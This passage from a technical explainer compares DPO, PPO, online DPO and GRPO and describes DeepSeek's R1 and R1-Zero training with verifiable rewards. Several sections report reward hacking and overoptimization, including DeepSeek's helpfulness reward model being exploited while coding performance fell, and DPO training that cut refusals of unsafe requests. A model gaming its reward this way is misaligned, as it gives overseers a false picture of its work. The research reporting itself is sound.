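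Their safety experiment suggests what goes wrong with DPO. The model had to put safety ahead of helpfulness, and separate learned models judged its answers. When training started from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. The preference pairs were unlike the model's earlier training data, and fine-tuning it first on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers somewhat less helpful. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated answers brought it to 99.9%, as safe as PPO but still much less helpful.

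DPO solved none of the problems in CodeContests, a harder set of competition programming problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it wrote many meaningless fragments. Its score of zero looks more like a collapsed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. Because PPO's reward came from running the programs against tests, the result favors PPO as an algorithm but is not evidence about learned reward models.

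Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap for general-purpose assistants. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on five preference datasets, using the same labeled pairs for both methods. Averaged over six kinds of test, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points (0.7 on average). Its advantage was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it scored 2.5 points lower than DPO in truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were far more likely to reason step by step on mathematics, even without worked examples in the prompt, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

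The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the same model trained with DPO averaged from 51.5 to 61.0 points. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on the best dataset only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on school mathematics rose from 53% to 58%. Another 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a wider mix of data, scored 79.8 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the first 13-billion-parameter model, yet the policy trained against it did slightly worse.

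Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on the newer Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1 points and PPO 64.9 or 65.8, depending on the reward model, but a PPO run with a different mix of prompts averaged only 58.9. DPO was a reasonable choice for a team without the computing power or experience to run PPO well, because it was simpler and scored less than two points below the two better PPO runs.

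### Fresh answers close most of the gap

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a reward model, and its training on the policy's latest answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the last of these. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the DPO loss and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the training answers. Never refreshing it gives ordinary offline DPO, where all the answers come from the starting model, and refreshing it at every step gives fully online DPO. They also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

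On mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known one, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution. On open-ended requests from real users, an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Athene scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The first results column below gives accuracy on the Math500 problem set, and the second gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. In that test, GPT-4 compares answers with those of a fixed rival model, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

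| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

On mathematics, the four methods trained on fresh answers scored too close together to rank, since each figure has a standard error of more than a point. On open-ended requests, online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Offline DPO trailed clearly on every benchmark. So the DPO loss itself does not seem to hurt performance, at least on this one model, if the answers are recent enough. On mathematics, answers from a copy of the policy up to 100 steps old worked as well as answers from the current policy. Using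 an older copy saves time because many machines can generate answers in parallel while training continues.

The offline pairs in this experiment came from the same model that DPO started from, so a mismatch between the data and the starting model, like the one in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, can't explain the gap. But the policy changed during training while the data stayed fixed.

Using a reward model again also brought back its faults. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer during training because Athene gave longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose the final version of each model by its length-adjusted reward.

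### A puzzle about information

If a reward model trained on the original pairs labels the fresh answers, its labels can't add any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the pairs, so it's odd that they help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum. Under these idealized conditions, the result holds regardless of how many pairs there are or which answers they cover.

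In practice, using a reward model worked better in an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, who trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarization task. They trained one policy with DPO directly on human comparisons. For the second, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post. They scored these with the reward model and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both DPO runs used the same loss, settings and number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the second policy's summaries better. The procedure also improved a policy that had already finished DPO on the human pairs, without new human labels.

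They tested several explanations. One was that offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy, as the coverage results in the previous section suggest. But both runs used the same regularizer, and other researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to offline DPO without fully closing the gap. Another was that extra answers, even redundant ones, make the best policy easier to find, just as a few more filled squares make a sudoku easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results.

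A third explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data. To test it, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the starting model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. A round of online DPO on top of offline DPO still helped, which counts against the explanation. However, online DPO from the starting model now only matched offline DPO. We would expect this if stale answers were the main problem, since the offline pairs here were as fresh as the online ones. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't conclusively ruled out any of these factors.

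### Is a scorer easier to learn than a policy?

Their explanation is that a reward model is simpler to learn than a policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognize a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn at every junction. If neural networks find simple functions with less data, a reward model can come close to the true reward before a policy trained on the same pairs comes close to the best behavior. The extra stage adds no information, but reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies a network can represent.

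To test whether this explanation holds for summaries, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to choose the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one. The evidence is indirect, though, and they claim only that this explanation had less evidence against it than the others.

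Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a mathematical version of the idea. A reward model has to score only finished answers. A policy writes one token at a time, so it also has to learn how promising each unfinished answer is. For the best policy, the value of an unfinished answer $p$ is

$$q^*(p) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid p)}\Big[e^{q^*(p,\,s)/\beta}\Big]$$

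where $s$ is the next token and $q^*$ of a finished answer is simply its reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and an answer can open with either of two words. After the first, the reference policy goes on to an ending worth 2 half the time and to an ending worth 0 the other half. After the second, the ending is always worth 1. The openings then have values of 1.43 and 1. A reward model has to learn only the three rewards, 2, 0 and 1. DPO also has to learn the difference of 0.43 between the openings, which depends on the habits of the reference policy as well as on what people want.

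People often care about only a few features of an answer, and a reward model can exploit this better than DPO can. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with two-token answers in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's is at least proportional to $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are about 69/$n$ and 1,000/$n$, ignoring constants.

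The proof needs a reward learner that searches for the few features that matter, which is too slow for large problems. A faster method has a guaranteed error that shrinks only as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes for which the researchers prove the limit on DPO. An experiment with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) was consistent with the theory. As the researchers cut the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward.

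### Cases in which DPO can win

A simple target helps only if the reward model can represent it. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens with unlimited data when the reward model, the policy, or both can't represent their targets.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the best behavior? | Which method gives the better policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach the best policy |
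| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | Neither: they tie |
| No | No, and their limits differ | Either can win |

When the policy network is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF still finds the best policy the network can represent, while DPO may find a worse one, as in the three-answer example of the previous section. Training on fresh answers doesn't always fix this. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it closer to RLHF.

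When the reward model is too limited but the policy is not, the reward model loses information that the policy can never recover. DPO avoids this loss by learning the best policy directly. This situation can arise in practice because reward models are often smaller than policies. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion. Shi and colleagues think a small reward model is often enough, though, because its target is simpler than the policy's.

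If the policy and the reward model have the same limitations, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO, because it fits its limited reward to the policy's current answers. This analysis assumes, however, that online DPO gets true human preferences for every new pair, while RLHF uses a reward model trained once on the reference policy's answers. RLHF should get some of the same benefit if it also collects new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

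Shi and colleagues checked these cases with GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. RLHF did better than online DPO when it had the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weakened, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

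They also suggest that PPO's weak reward model explains why DPO beat it in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the PPO run that used the classifier's true scores.

### How good is the implicit reward?

Under ideal conditions, a DPO policy is the best policy for its implicit reward. Its quality therefore depends on how well that reward predicts people's choices on answers outside the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on each of three datasets, then checked how often the reward model and the policy's implicit reward scored the preferred answer higher.

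On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, by having a different model write them.

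These seemingly small differences matter more when the scorer labels data for further training. Lin and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. A first round of DPO on the original data raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds, using either an explicit reward model or the DPO policy's own implicit reward to choose the preference pairs. The win rate rose slightly to 11.1% with the implicit reward, and to 13.9% with the explicit reward model.

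Swamy and colleagues found the explicit reward model more accurate than DPO's implicit one even on pairs from the training distribution, where Lin and colleagues had found them equally accurate. They also tested an intermediate design, which scores an answer by its log-probability under the trained policy, without a reference policy. Its accuracy fell between the other two, so some of the lost accuracy seems to come from building the score token by token, and some from measuring it against a reference policy. The three designs ranked in the same order when each was used to choose the best of many summaries.

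Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of an answer. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios for the exact tokens in the answer, so training on one phrasing may carry over poorly to another with the same meaning. They found that implicit rewards depend more on such surface cues than explicit ones do, and often do worse when the wording changes.

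They also dispute that an implicit reward model struggles because it has to produce good answers as well as recognize them. This poses a problem for Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which relies on policies being harder to learn than scorers. Several teams have found the accuracy gap in experiments, though mostly with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

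### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes much less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, log-ratios of −3 for the preferred answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, and so the same loss. But at −3 and −6, the preferred answer is about 20 times less likely than under the reference policy, and the rejected answer about 400 times less likely.

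The probability that the two answers lose goes to other answers. Suppose each of the two had a probability of 20% under the reference policy. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 reduce these to about 1% and 0.05%. All the other answers together rise from 60% to almost 99%, and nobody has compared any of them with the preferred one.

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that the lost probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

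Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the network, such as two refusals that differ only in phrasing. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers that of the preferred one, and the model becomes less likely to refuse at all. They devised a similarity score that finds the pairs most responsible, and removing those pairs largely prevented the damage. This makes the failure easier to avoid, but only for people who know to look for it, because it doesn't show up in the training loss.

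One common remedy adds a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Lanchantin and colleagues tried it on mathematics with fresh answers and saw no benefit. Without the term, the probability of the preferred answers hadn't fallen much. Fresh answers may therefore protect against displacement too. But their pairs always set a correct solution against an incorrect one, and this difference from pairs of similar refusals could also explain the result.

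In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) considered a reference policy that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO, IPO or a similar loss improves the policy on the poor prompts, it must make it worse on the ideal ones. At the reference policy both log-ratios are zero, and for almost any set of preferences, moving the policy can still lower the loss. The same regularization applies to every prompt, so the policy moves even where it should stay. But RLHF's exact solution also changes an already ideal reference policy, because it multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ on every prompt. The result is therefore a reason to look for a different objective, but not to prefer a separate reward model.

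### Overoptimization without a reward model

The DPO paper, by Rafailov and colleagues, asked what reward overoptimization would look like without a separate reward model to exploit, and whether a slight drop in its dialogue results late in training was an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov and a larger team, later found that performance under DPO and related methods rises and then falls, as it does under RLHF. The decline often began before training had gone through the dataset once, so stopping after one pass does not reliably prevent it.

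Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that any policy PPO could reach by exploiting a flawed reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. But PPO can't reach some policies that minimize the DPO loss, because that loss also lets probability move to answers the data don't cover. In their example, the data compare two answers, and the reference policy never gives a third possible answer. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the preferred one 10% of the time still minimizes the DPO loss, but PPO's KL penalty rules it out.

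The example is extreme, since DPO's derivation assumes that the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23, even though the data didn't cover that answer. The explicit reward model also scored some uncovered answers too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low because its KL penalty applies to every answer the policy generates. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only like early stopping, so it may be less effective at keeping those probabilities low over a long training run.

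Overoptimization is also harder to notice with offline DPO. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's current answers, and people can compare those scores with their own judgment. The DPO loss measures only how well the policy separates preferred from rejected answers in a fixed dataset, and the loss can keep improving while the answers the policy generates get worse. To catch the decline, a developer has to sample answers from the policy during training and have people or another model judge them.

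## How do verifiable rewards work, and why did reasoning models adopt them?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and the result is the reward, so no reward model has to score the answers. Xu and colleagues used this method with PPO on programming problems, and Lanchantin and colleagues used it in their mathematics experiments.

RLVR became widespread with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Their developers wanted to train for thousands of steps and expected a policy to exploit the flaws in a learned reward model long before training ended. The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its models R1-Zero and R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone, but also used learned reward models to make R1 helpful and safe.

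### Learned judges of mathematics

Before RLVR, researchers trained networks to judge mathematical work. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school mathematics problems, because the language models of the time often failed at them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on human-written solutions, then used them to generate 100 new solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone and trained a second network, the verifier, to predict these marks. On a new problem, the first model generated 100 solutions and the verifier selected one. Adding the verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With 6-billion-parameter models, generating more solutions improved results up to about 400 per problem, after which results got worse. Cobbe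 and colleagues suspected that a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

This verifier was an outcome reward model, meaning it learned from final results. Some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so some of its training labels were wrong. A process reward model, which Uesato and colleagues worked on in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023, scores each step of a solution instead. Cobbe and colleagues had already moved in that direction by having their verifier make a prediction after every token. It learned more slowly than a version that judged only finished solutions, but became more accurate.

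### From a learned score to a check

Cobbe and colleagues needed a learned verifier because the correct answer to a new problem isn't available. The answers to training problems are known, so they labeled each training solution by comparing its final answer with the known one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this comparison to reward the policy directly.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models that followed the Tülu 2 model used by Ivison and colleagues. The models first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from preference pairs that compared their own answers with those of other models, and finally trained with RLVR. Here RLVR supplemented preference training.

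In its simplest form the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if answer } y \text{ passes the check for prompt } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Averaged over the policy's answers, this is the policy's pass rate. The check depends on the task:

- In mathematics, each problem comes with a known final answer. The model writes its own in a fixed place, such as a box, and software compares the two. The software has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, so it usually needs some algebra.
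- In programming, software runs the model's code on test cases and compares the output with the correct output.
- In instruction following, software can check the parts of a request that have a precise form. It can count paragraphs, for example, or look for a forbidden word, but it can't tell whether the paragraphs are any good.

These checks test only the outcome, not the working. They also carry less information than a reward model's score, because two wrong solutions both earn 0 even if one is nonsense and the other has a single mistake in its last line.

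### Group relative policy optimization

A reward of 1 is unremarkable on an easy problem and a rare success on a hard one, so the training algorithm has to know what to expect. PPO uses a value function for this, a second network that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced GRPO, which does without the second network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$, the amount by which it beat the expectation, is

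$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's rewards are spread.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the other six less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

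If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

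Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the answers, so $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and measures how much more likely answer $i$ has become since. The clip function keeps $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the objective stops improving once a correct answer is 1.2 times as likely as it was originally, or a wrong answer is 0.8 times as likely. GRPO uses clipping, taken from PPO, to stop one batch of answers from changing the policy too much. *DeepSeekMath* applies the formula token by token, and when only the final result is rewarded, every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

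GRPO estimates the KL divergence from each sampled answer as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the answer's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference to write the answer, $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19.

PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek's researchers thought this might discourage long answers, because the penalty builds up as the answer grows. GRPO subtracts the penalty from the objective instead. The researchers also periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest policy (every 400 steps in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model), so the policy could end up far from where it began. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

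RLHF could not easily let the model move far from its starting point, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A program that compares two numbers is just as reliable when the text around them is strange, so with verifiable rewards there is much less reason to keep the model close to where it started.

GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly convenience. DeepSeek's researchers compared the two on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO has a setting, $\lambda$, that controls how much it relies on the value function's estimates for unfinished answers. At 0.95, the default in most open PPO code, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where the final reward counts in full, it did nearly as well. The researchers thought that value functions are unreliable for long reasoning because a model may later revise or contradict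 what it wrote first, which makes the result hard to predict from a partial solution. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, poor tuning of PPO made the competing method look better than it was.

### GRPO began with a learned reward model

In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO used a learned reward model to score answers, although people now associate the method with verifiable rewards. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, DeepSeek trained the reward model using a procedure called Math-Shepherd. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions, trained on about 144,000 questions and wrote 64 answers to each. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. On school problems in Chinese similar to GSM8K's, which this stage of training did not include, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.6%.

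GRPO works well with reward models because it compares only answers to the same prompt, and a reward model's scores are meaningful only when comparing such answers.

*DeepSeekMath* also tried GRPO with a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer. Each step's reward is normalized, and a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards for the steps that end at or after it. A mistaken step can therefore lower the advantage of the tokens in and before it, but not of those after it. Another version retrained the reward model as the policy improved, using the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% older data. The researchers worried that an old reward model might not be good enough to supervise a new policy, a problem similar to one Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017.

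The training algorithm and the source of the reward are therefore separate choices, and researchers have tried all six of these combinations:

| Algorithm | With a learned reward model | With a program's check |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ouyang and colleagues, on general requests | Xu and colleagues, on programming |
| GRPO | *DeepSeekMath*, on mathematics | *DeepSeek-R1*, on mathematics, code, science and logic |
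| DPO with fresh answers | Lanchantin and colleagues, on open-ended requests | Lanchantin and colleagues, on mathematics |

When a model trained by GRPO with verifiable rewards beats one trained by PPO with a reward model, the comparison alone can't show whether the algorithm or the reward was responsible.

### R1-Zero: reasoning from rules alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, without first teaching it to imitate worked solutions. It used a short template to instruct the model to reason and then answer. It applied rules to reward correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and to check that the reasoning was between the required markers. DeepSeek put no other constraint on the reasoning because its researchers wanted to see what would develop.

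DeepSeek's reasoning problems included 26,000 in mathematics, at least 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The mathematics problems ranged from regional contests to international olympiads, and each answer was a number, an expression or an equation.

In the paper DeepSeek released in January 2025, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. After training, it scored 86.7% when it answered each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counted. Nature published a version of the paper that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and a Nature Asia press release gives the single-attempt score as 77.9%. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH,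 accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Training problems came only from competitions held before 2023, and DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with the test questions. Its researchers acknowledge that this method can't catch paraphrases, so some older benchmarks may have leaked into the base model's training data. This leakage could inflate the final scores, but it would not easily explain such a steep rise during reinforcement learning.

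The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither rule rewarded length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. Word counts can't show that the model was checking its work, but accuracy rose over the same period, which is some evidence that the extra writing was useful.

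R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages partway through. Both problems would bother a human judge, but the reward rules didn't cover them, so they didn't lower the model's reward.

Training R1-Zero from its existing base model cost much less than building a large model from scratch. It took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000.

### Why DeepSeek kept reward models out of reasoning

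*DeepSeek-R1* gives two main reasons for not using neural reward models in this part of the training. The policy may learn to exploit the reward model during a long run, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining it to keep up would take more computing power and complicate the pipeline.

Process reward models had further problems. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and harder to decide whether a step is right. Models did not label steps reliably enough, and people could not label enough of them. DeepSeek tried a process reward model early on and found it good at picking the best of several finished answers, but in large-scale training the benefit was small for the extra computation.

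The researchers also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, in which a learned value model guides a search through possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and they could not train a value model precise enough to keep improving the policy. They settled on rule-based rewards after two kinds of learned evaluator had worked poorly.

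The paper documents only one case of reward hacking, which involved the reward model for helpfulness. As the policy's score from that model rose, its performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. This fits the curves that Gao and colleagues found, but it doesn't test a reward model trained to judge reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* had used such a model successfully, though with a much smaller policy and answers limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with 32,768 in DeepSeek's later 32-billion-parameter run. DeepSeek showed that rules were enough to produce strong reasoning, but not that a learned reward model would have failed.

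Rule-based rewards also cost less. Exams and programming contests already come with answers or tests, which can be used to grade any number of attempts without a person reading them or writing a model solution. The labels are also less open to dispute. One researcher said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that preferences about text are subjective and so an imperfect fit for reward-based training, while answers to mathematics and code problems can be verified.

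In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher called DeepSeek's R1 "quite influential" in work on reinforcement learning for language models during 2025.

### How reward models returned in R1

R1-Zero was a demonstration, and R1 was meant for users. DeepSeek trained it in four stages, starting again from DeepSeek-V3-Base:

1. The model imitated thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning. DeepSeek took solutions from R1-Zero, kept the ones with correct answers, and had people and another language model rewrite them in a more natural style.
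2. It trained on reasoning tasks with the same kind of rules as R1-Zero, plus a reward for staying in one language. This reward was the share of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it slightly reduced coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find consistent text easier to read.
3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 new examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct solutions written by the model from the second stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
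4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request. Rules still rewarded mathematics, code and logic, while learned reward models scored general requests.

The language reward in the second stage expresses a human preference as a formula. Readability as a whole is hard to express this way, so DeepSeek also needed people to rewrite and check the examples in the first stage.

The third stage also uses a learned judge. Some problems have a known answer, but software can't easily check whether the model's answer matches it. For these, DeepSeek gave the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote an analysis and then marked the answer correct or incorrect. Researchers call this a model-based verifier, as opposed to a rule-based one. It has an easier task than Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, which had to judge solutions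 without seeing the right answer.

The fourth stage used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each trained on ranked answers as in ordinary RLHF. DeepSeek used about 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that a user would read, so that it would interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, since harmful material could appear in the reasoning too.

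The order of the stages may matter. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised to cover R1, suggests that preference rewards became workable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. DeepSeek did not report a run with the order reversed, so this is an interpretation.

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, close to the later figure for R1-Zero. On the open-ended requests of AlpacaEval 2.0, it scored 87.6%, against 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The two models differed in much more than R1's reward models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reward models contributed. On a Chinese test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek-V3's 68.0%, mainly because its safety training led it to refuse some of the questions. DeepSeek's researchers estimate that it would have scored above 70% without that training.

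### Which tasks suit verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards require tasks whose answers are known or can be tested. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, so the method covered only part of mathematics.

Developers can sometimes build a missing test with help from a language model. For its example programming solutions, DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek ran submissions known to be correct to find and discard invalid test cases, then selected tests that incorrect submissions failed. A program did the final checking with these tests.

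The answer should also be hard to guess, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as careful reasoning. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a random choice would be correct between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

Checking must be fast because training requires millions of checks. In the 32-billion-parameter run, each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, and the run lasted more than 10,000 steps, for a total of over five million checks. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but running code is slower, and DeepSeek had to schedule its tests alongside other work to hide the delay. A week-long laboratory experiment could supply an equally objective reward, but it would be too slow to repeat millions of times.

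R1 improved less over DeepSeek-V3 in software engineering than in mathematics. Its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, was about twice V3's (79.8% against 39.2%). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, it solved 49.2% against V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek's researchers attributed the smaller gain to limited reinforcement learning data for software engineering and expected the next version to do better.

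Finally, the policy must already succeed some of the time when training starts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer only about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does about 47% of the time. If the policy never succeeds, every attempt gets zero reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce, whereas a reward model could still score one failed attempt higher than another.

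The strength of the starting model therefore matters a lot. DeepSeek applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and after more than 10,000 steps the model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. Another copy of the same model was trained to imitate the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own, and solved 72.6%. The smaller model learned far better from a stronger model's solutions than by searching for solutions itself.

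## Can a program that checks answers be gamed as a reward model can?

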